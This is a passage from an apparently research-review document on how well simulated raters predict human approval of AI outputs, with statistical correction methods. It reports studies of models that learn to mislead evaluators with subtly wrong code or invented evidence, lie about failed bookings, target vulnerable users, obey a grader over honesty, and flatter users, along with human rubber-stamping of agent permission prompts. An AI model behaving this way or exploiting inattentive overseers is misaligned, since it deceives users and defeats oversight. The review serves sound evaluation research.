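| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simulated rater | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

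Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers and programs were correct hardly more often than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up with an error rate above 50 percent, which is worse than chance.

The programming result is the most relevant to simulated raters. In a pilot study, evaluators usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs. Wen and colleagues imitated them with an automatic check that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The check's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people, so it was a good simulated rater by the usual standard of the human ceiling. After the model was trained to pass this check, human approval rose by 14.3 points and the evaluators' error rate by 14.4. Since correctness barely changed, almost all of the extra approvals must have gone to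 incorrect programs.

The trained model's incorrect programs were more tangled and had fewer of the helper functions that make code easy to follow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find. On the question-answering task, the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing.

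Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors. The training method doesn't explain them either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

The simulated rater correctly predicted that people would approve more programs after training, but those people would not have endorsed many of their approvals after seeing the full test results. A developer who checked the simulated rater only against ten-minute human verdicts would have seen agreement and concluded that the model had improved. With an hour per program, evaluators would presumably have caught more errors, so the size of the effect depends on the time limits. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters.

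### Simulated users who reward harmful behaviour

User approval gives a model more to exploit than approval from paid evaluators, because a conversation contains clues about who will give the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings. In one, the user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to mark the model down when it reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it.

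In another setting, which resembled therapy, some simulated users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, while others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users approved of the encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Average approval would not reveal this problem. More than a third of tests with 50 randomly chosen users would include nobody from the 2 percent. If a test did include such users, they would give the harmful reply a thumbs-up, so the rating would look normal either way. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language also often showed little or no change.

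Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in safety training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' benchmark scores, so the models looked safer than they were. They then had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which the judge was less likely to notice.

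Williams and colleagues tested no real users, and point out that an experiment on real users would be expensive and might be unethical. They also wrote the rules for when their simulated users gave approval, and consider one of the four settings unrealistic. The study therefore shows that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users would reward it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a related pattern in simulated sales, elections and social media, where models that won more approval from simulated audiences also behaved worse.

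### Models that follow the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a particular trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its users, as long as the grader rewards what the users want.

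The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

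The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

Højmark and colleagues got similar results with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or company leaders. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two. The researchers checked whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none sufficient.

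The experiment involved no human raters, and models with safety training may behave differently. But it suggests another way a simulated rater's approval could fail to predict people's approval. A model that keeps its promises only because it expects a grader to reward honesty would do well in a simulated test of honesty, but it might break its promises to a customer if it no longer expected a grader to check.

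### Letting the rater see what happens next

In the refund example, the false claim works because the rater judges before anyone has looked at the account. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *RLHS* by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. In their example, a shop's chatbot advises customers on which product to buy. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution but can learn about the resolution only from the chatbot.

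Liang and colleagues trained two chatbots on preferences from the same simulated customer, played by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For the first chatbot, the customer compared two shops' service after choosing what to buy. For the second, the customer also learned whether the chosen product had the required feature. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by claiming that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't change what the customer finds after the purchase. The chatbot gains nothing from misleading the customer even if a simulated outcome is wrong, as long as the error doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

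The researchers then tested both chatbots in an online study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. They rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The benefit score is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price.

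| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Benefit score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. After people learned the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. The first chatbot had given false information in 80 percent of the scenarios and the second in none.

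The simulated customer's preferences seem to have been realistic. In a separate study of ten scenarios, it always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a rater that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten. But the result suggests that the first chatbot failed because immediate approval was the wrong target, and that training it on real customers' immediate approval would probably have led to similar behaviour.

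Participants in the online study saw prepared replies and spent no money of their own, and the success of a purchase depended on a single feature. The consequences of medical or career advice are much harder to simulate. The study still shows that a simulated rater can be more useful than a faithful copy of a real one, if it has information that real users get only later.

### Training with simulated users and testing with people

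Few projects train a model with simulated users and then ask real people about the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) did so with several simulators, keeping the starting model and the LLM judges the same. The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user. The most realistic was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

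Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but brought no detectable gain with people. In a study, 283 participants compared two assistants' replies side by side while working on a piece of writing. They preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time.

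Testing with a different simulator would have exposed only part of the problem. When Suh and colleagues paired the assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, and the other trained assistant scored almost 22 points higher. This test ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it still showed a large gain for the role-play-trained assistant, in which people saw no improvement. The test used the same LLM judges that had supplied the training rewards, so both assistants may have learned to please those judges. The assistants were also small, with 3 billion parameters, and people tested them only on writing tasks.

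*CollabLLM* (2025) had more success with simulated conversations. It rewarded responses for their estimated contribution to the rest of the conversation, and in a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose 17.6 percent and the time they spent fell 10.4 percent. In *UserRL* (2025), agents tended to do better with people than with simulated users, but the people were only five computer-science students, who sometimes gave hints despite instructions not to reveal the answers. More recent work often doesn't test the trained models with people, and *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training simulators and agents, says that transfer to human users "remains untested".

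### When the rater only measures

Despite these results, a simulated rater may still be a good measure of systems that have never trained on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta fitted a reward model to a million responses from the company's chatbot to predict whether a user would react with a heart. They used the model first to measure versions of the chatbot and later to train them. Across ten versions that had not trained on it, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. With only ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

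Han and colleagues then trained new versions to score higher. The most strongly trained version got 28 percent more hearts from real users, an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 responses. Its score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16 percent. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some cases it said goodbye in every message. A milder version got 9.7 percent more hearts and scored 4 percent lower on helpfulness.

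After training, the reward model still predicted the direction of users' reactions, but a heart reaction had become a worse sign that an answer was helpful. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed the same kind of failure. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulated score stopped predicting people's choices at all. More human ratings of the usual kind would reveal this failure but not the first. To detect the first, a developer needs judgments from people who have had time to check the work or have seen its consequences. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

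Measuring and training also overlap, because a developer who tests many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting partly for the rater's errors. Suppose the true quality of 20 versions has a standard deviation of one point, and the rater's random errors have the same standard deviation. The winner will score about 2.6 points above average but will be only about 1.3 points better. Picking it is still a good decision, but the developer should not promise customers the full 2.6 points. This selection is much weaker than training, which can produce behaviour that none of the original versions showed.

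A rater that had no part in training can also share errors with one that did. The formula that Liu and colleagues' models learned from one judge worked on two others, including GPT-4.1. Some errors exist before training. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), LLM judges preferred current models' versions of academic paper sections to the versions published by human experts 63.5 to 84.6 percent of the time. If the experts' versions are better, as the researchers assume, these judges are already poor measures of academic writing, and training models to win their approval would make the writing worse.

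## Approval records from deployed systems

Most of the human verdicts so far came from people whose task was to judge. Someone who approves an AI agent's work in a deployed system usually has other things to do, and the software logs the decision however much thought went into it. These logs contain far more decisions than researchers could pay people to make, and the decisions have consequences. But no researcher controls what comes up for approval, so a change in the approval rate could come from a change in the work or in the people judging it.

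### Code reviewers who approved more and commented less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written patches on GitHub. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. A reviewer can approve a patch, request changes or only comment, and most of these reviews were only comments. The share of approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier part of the reviewers' histories to 36.8 percent in the later part. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest didn't change.

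The reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code. The average fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Meanwhile, the approval rate for human-written patches in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June.

The paper's conclusion cites only a larger, 14.5-point rise in approval of AI-written patches, from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in the latest. This figure pools all reviewers, and the mix of reviewers may differ between the tenths. The median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so if Yu and colleagues sorted reviews by their place in each reviewer's sequence, with everyone's first few in the first tenth, at least half of the reviewers would be missing from the last tenth. The rise could then have occurred because the busiest reviewers had been more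 lenient all along.

If the tenths instead came from dividing each person's history, the mix of reviewers would stay about the same. The figures fit this reading, since the first five tenths average 29.3 percent and the last five 36.7, close to the results for the two halves of each person's history. The larger figure would then mostly reflect the same trend over a longer span, because a steady rise is almost twice as large between the first and last tenths as between the two halves. The safest estimate is 6.1 points, which compares each reviewer with themselves and weights everyone equally.

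The reason approval rose is less clear. The agents' code may have improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and METR's maintainers found better code quality in patches from a newer model. Yu and colleagues point out that the typical patch did not get smaller, but its quality could still have improved.

Reviewers may also have learned to trust the agents. Someone who has seen thirty good patches from an agent can reasonably check the next one less closely, as they might with a colleague. Yu and colleagues instead favour the explanation that reviewers stopped looking properly. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more patches but inspect them just as carefully, whereas comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most.

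That argument is weak because better code would draw fewer comments even if reviewers looked just as hard. An approval also probably needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose, whatever the cause. The median time between the opening of a patch and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the patch may have spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

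The fall in approval of human-written patches is the best evidence that reviewers did not become more lenient in general. However, this evidence is based on monthly averages, because only 26 reviewers had enough data for within-person comparisons. The two trends could also have a common cause. If agents took over the easy work that people used to submit, the remaining human-written patches would be harder to approve.

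Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the rise was justified. Giving reviewers some January patches again in July, as anchor items, would help to show whether reviewers had relaxed their standards or the code had improved. This matters to developers because a simulated rater fitted to the early verdicts would predict too few approvals later in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

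### Permission prompts

Coding agents ask for approval while they work, for example before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of these permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. The rate also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that allow certain commands automatically. The contrast with approval rates for plans is more informative, although the two decisions differ. A plan is a readable proposal that a user may reject just to request a revision,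 while a permission prompt interrupts work already under way.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to find out how many approval prompts people check. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

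Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people, and the drop between them may not be due to fatigue. Testers who had already got through 50 prompts when they saw the command may have been fast clickers from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Knowing that they were being evaluated, though not on what, may have made them more careful.

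Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because an agent that rarely stops for permission can do more work. It published them to explain why the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. It doesn't say how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. The human result doesn't depend on the classifier, though, and testers would have missed most of the dangerous commands even if they had caught three times as many.

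Independent surveys also suggest that many people approve requests without looking closely. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third of 115 software practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that checking requests defeats the purpose of a fast agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 77 percent said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

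Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not significant. A simulated rater that had learned a developer's standards from code reviews would therefore poorly predict what the same developer allows an agent to do.

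Some approval prompts give even an attentive user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

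Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

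That is plausible, but users who have switched off the prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so interruptions may replace refusals without adding scrutiny. Many interruptions are also not objections. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have worked differently from the start. Still, a log that recorded only answers to prompts would miss much of experienced users' supervision.

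A developer using these records could design a simulated rater either to predict what people approve or to stop dangerous commands. In the tester study, a program that approved everything would have agreed with the testers on 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86 percent. The classifier agreed with them on only 247, or 23 percent, mainly because it blocked 800 commands that they approved. The program that approves everything would therefore predict the testers' decisions on these commands much better than the classifier, but it would never stop a dangerous command.

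To match recorded approvals, a simulated rater has to copy people's inattention. Such a rater is useful for predicting how often users will click "approve", and therefore how often an agent will have to stop. A rater that matches what people would decide after careful reading will mispredict those clicks, but it is the better choice for deciding which commands are safe. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

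Some evidence suggests that people approve actions they would not endorse. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in which a classifier made the approval decisions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may have other causes. But the 6.3 percent figure shows that a logged approval does not mean the user wanted the result.

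### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Recorded approval can mislead even when people read an answer carefully, because they may like it and still be worse off. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

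The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without live users, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers'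 impressions because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The offline tests correctly predicted that users in the A/B tests would react well, but both kinds of test missed how the model's behaviour would affect people over time. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Short-term feedback also favoured the misleading shop chatbot in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, which customers rated well until they learned what they had bought.

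OpenAI published no figures on how many users disliked the update or how strongly the A/B tests had favoured it. The testers' doubts also look more convincing in hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so the episode can't show how much weight such doubts deserve. But it does show that offline scores and live reactions can both be favourable when an update has a serious problem.

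OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release. According to the first account, OpenAI was also revising how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

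### Offline scores and live outcomes

The GPT-4o episode is a single launch, but a developer wants to know how often offline scores predict live results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a study of LLM judges that predict the winners of A/B tests on web pages, explains why a high success rate may mean little. In published collections of such tests, the changed page usually beats the original, so a judge that always picks the changed page is right about 75 to 85 percent of the time without helping anyone choose between the pages. Most of the paper's results, from tests with hypotheses fixed in advance, were negative, and its one promising method was inconclusive on new data.

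On a harder test, the scores from Meta's reward model for heart reactions closely tracked the size of the change in hearts across ten versions of a chatbot. A quick reaction may not reflect lasting satisfaction, but Han and colleagues found some connection between hearts and continued use. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of responses on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. They caution that long-term outcomes such as continued use can be much harder to predict than hearts.

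*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, compared offline predictions with the results of 27 live experiments on an AI assistant. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back for a new session within six hours. They ran it on each version's responses to a fixed set of 4,832 conversations and compared its scores with the change in user engagement over seven days of live testing.

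In a batch of five experiments, the classifier on its own picked the wrong version in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability levels. A corrected score combined the classifier's result with three other pieces of information, including which model was in the higher capability tier. The researchers fixed the formula before these experiments began, then tested it unchanged on eight more. The table shows the results of that later test, counting a prediction as correct if the live experiment found a statistically significant change in the predicted direction.

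| Versions compared | Significant live changes | Score | Changes predicted | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier (78 comparisons) | 33 | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Same tier (78 comparisons) | 33 | Corrected score | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35 comparisons) | 35 | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Different tiers (35 comparisons) | 35 | Corrected score | 33 | 33 | 0 |

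The classifier was useful for comparing similar models but misleading for comparing different ones. Baker and Kramer described the same pattern with surrogate endpoints in medicine. The correction worked mainly because the formula took account of the tier. In the earlier batch, the errors came back when the researchers removed that information, and the tier alone predicted the direction almost perfectly. The correction therefore mostly added information that the developers already had about the models, and did little to improve the assessment of the responses themselves.

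Meta uses the score mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between versions of the assistant's instructions. These comparisons are usually within one tier, where the corrected score had no clear advantage over the classifier. Either could still help a team decide which versions to test live, since neither predicted a change in the wrong direction. But about 40 percent of the changes they predicted did not show up clearly in the live experiment.

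Li and colleagues also compared their score with five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers. They graded each method from 0 to 100, with lower grades for both false alarms and missed changes. On 157 comparisons, the corrected score got 72, the classifier alone got 55, and the other five got between 0 and 47. If those five were built to measure the quality of responses, their low grades may only reflect the difference between quality and engagement.

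Adding a user simulator may help. On 130 comparisons, the same kind of measure rose from 68 to 82 when a simulator continued each conversation for three turns before the classifier scored it. With eight turns, the measure was 76. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three turns raised it by only 7 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 7 to a gain of 24.

All the predictions predate the live experiments, so this is stronger evidence than a formula fitted to known results, although the researchers chose the analysis afterwards. They also warn that "engagement is not user welfare". A user may return within six hours because the assistant was helpful, or because its first answer didn't work. Even a score that predicted engagement perfectly would not distinguish between these cases, and a developer relying on it might well have approved the GPT-4o update.

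Live tests can also measure something closer to a benefit. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that used an LLM judge, aligned with human ratings, to control the quality of short explanations for its recommendations. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the service showed these explanations to some members and no explanations to the rest. With explanations, sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3 percent, and viewing of titles they had not watched before rose by 0.2 percent. The test shows that explanations helped slightly, but not that those the judge scored higher helped more.

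All these results concern averages over many users. Individual reactions were harder to predict in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), in which real users gave their opinions of a personalised research assistant. Four LLM judges saw the same papers and other context as the users, along with six examples, and predicted whether a user liked a particular output. The test set had two liked outputs for each disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better. To make the task harder, the researchers chose one of the two liked outputs for its similarity in style to the disliked one, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a style that users disliked.

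## Estimating human acceptance from many simulated and few human ratings

A simulated rater can help to estimate human acceptance even if nobody trusts its individual ratings. People rate a random sample of the items it has rated, and the developer uses the differences between the human and simulated ratings in that sample to correct the remaining simulated ratings.

Suppose an agent has handled 10,000 refund requests, and a simulated rater approves 72 percent of the results. Both people and the simulated rater judge the results of another 400 requests, drawn at random from the same source.

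| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rater approves | 220 | 64 | 284 (71%) |
| Simulated rater rejects | 24 | 92 | 116 (29%) |
| Total | 244 (61%) | 156 (39%) | 400 |

The 400 human verdicts alone give an estimated acceptance rate of 61 percent, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The 10,000 simulated verdicts are useful only if adding them makes this estimate more accurate.

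### Inverting the error formula

The oldest correction solves the earlier formula for the approval rate, $a$, to get the acceptance rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. In the example, the simulated rater's sensitivity is 220/244, or 0.90, and its specificity is 92/156, or 0.59. The estimate is therefore (0.72 + 0.59 − 1)/0.49, or 63 percent.

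The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.0 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulated rater. The error is large because dividing by 0.49 roughly doubles every sampling error in the numerator, and because the specificity was estimated from only 156 items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than the same number of human ratings used alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when the acceptance rate is 50 percent, and higher at any other rate.

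None of the seven LLM judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the condition is met depends on the task as well as the judge.

The estimator can also give impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether titles that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

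The problem is more serious when a developer estimates the error rates on one system and applies them to another. The rater described earlier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, but its specificity falls to 0.5 on a system with a polished style. It approves 72 percent of the polished system's work and 66 percent of a plainer system's, although people accept 55 and 60 percent. Correcting both figures with the plainer system's error rates gives 70 and 60 percent. The polished system's false lead grows from six points to ten because the correction enlarges every difference in approval rates, including differences caused by the rater's errors.

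Fiedler found the same effect in the biology comparison described earlier, in which two judges ranked Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 although Gemma was more accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Gemma's false deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points with one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the 95 percent intervals to about 100 points or more.

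Checking whether the error rates differ significantly is not enough protection. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in Se + Sp − 1 between them was not significant for either judge. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

### Adding the average difference

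Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by anything. It takes the simulated average on the large set and adds the average human-minus-simulated difference on the small one:

$$\hat{p} = \underbrace{0.72}_{\text{simulated, 10,000 items}} + \underbrace{(0.61 - 0.71)}_{\text{human minus simulated, 400 items}} = 0.62$$

The simulated rater may be wrong in any way, as long as the 400 items are a random sample of the same system's work. If the rater is ten points too generous on average, the sample will show this, whatever the cause.

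The precision depends on how much the difference varies from item to item. It is −1 on the 16 percent of items that only the simulated rater approves, +1 on the 6 percent that only people accept, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.16 + 0.06 − 0.10², or 0.21, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.21}{400}} \approx 0.023$$

That is 2.3 points, barely better than the 2.4 from the human ratings alone. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so judging a million more items with the simulated rater would hardly help.

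A better version uses the simulated verdicts more cautiously. In the sample, people accepted 77 percent of the items that the simulated rater approved and 21 percent of those it rejected. Applying these rates to the 7,200 approvals and 2,800 rejections in the large set gives an acceptance rate of about 61.6 percent. This is almost the same as choosing the best weight, $\lambda$, in the formula

$$\hat{p} = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{simulated average on large set} - \text{simulated average on sample})$$

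The other methods are also versions of this formula. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and Fiedler shows that setting it to 1/(Se + Sp − 1) gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

| Method | Weight $\lambda$ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0 | 61.0% | 2.4 points |
| Best weight | 0.55 | 61.5% | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 62.0% | 2.3 points |
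| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0 | 63.0% | 4.0 points |

All four estimates start from the human average and differ only in how they adjust for a one-point gap between the simulated rater's approval rates, which were 71 percent on the sample and 72 percent on the large set. The gap suggests the sample contained slightly worse work than usual. Rogan-Gladen doubles the gap because this rater understates true differences by half. The best weight roughly halves it because some of the gap is probably chance.

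With the best weight, the 400 human ratings are as informative as about 550 human ratings alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that even ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also showed that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the best-weighted version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. For scores on a scale, a more flexible model of how human scores depend on simulated ones can be even more precise.

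Lee and colleagues emphasise one advantage of Rogan-Gladen, which is that it still works when the human-rated sample and the new work contain different shares of acceptable work, provided the rater's error rates stay the same. Suppose people accept 50 percent of an old sample. The simulated rater approves 90 percent of the work people accept and rejects 70 percent of the work they don't, so it approves 60 percent overall. The agent then improves until people would accept 80 percent of its work, and the rater approves 78 percent. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 80 percent, while subtracting the old ten-point difference gives 68 percent. But a better agent may also make different kinds of mistakes, which would change the rater's error rates, so having people rate a new random sample is safer than either correction.

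Better weighting can't fully correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the best-weighted method used separate human labels for each model. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times the true lead of 4.8 points.

### How many human ratings a simulated rater can save

The saving depends on the correlation, $\rho$, between simulated and human verdicts on individual items. With unlimited simulated verdicts, each human rating is worth at most

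$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

ratings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can beat this for yes-or-no verdicts on a random sample. In the refund example, $\rho$ is 0.53 and the limit is 1.39, so the 400 ratings could never be worth more than about 555. Halving the number of human ratings requires a correlation of 0.71, and reducing it to a tenth requires 0.95.

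Simulated and human ratings can agree often yet have little correlation. If people accept 90 percent of a system's work and a simulated rater approves 90 percent at random, the two agree 82 percent of the time and have the same average approval rate. But their correlation is zero, so the simulated ratings don't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

Their best-known result is that a simulated rater can at most double the value of human ratings when it agrees with people no more often than people accept the system's outputs. Suppose people accept 90 of 100 outputs, and a simulated rater rejects all ten failures but also ten good outputs. It agrees with people 90 percent of the time, yet 100 human ratings combined with its ratings are worth at most 180 human ratings alone. When failures are rare, even a few false rejections make it hard to tell how many of the rejected outputs are failures.

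The refund example doesn't meet the condition, because agreement, at 78 percent, is higher than acceptance, at 61 percent. Dorner and colleagues also give a looser limit for such cases. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each human rating is worth at most four human ratings used without the judge. If it makes a quarter as many, each is worth at most eight. The actual saving in human ratings in the example is much smaller.

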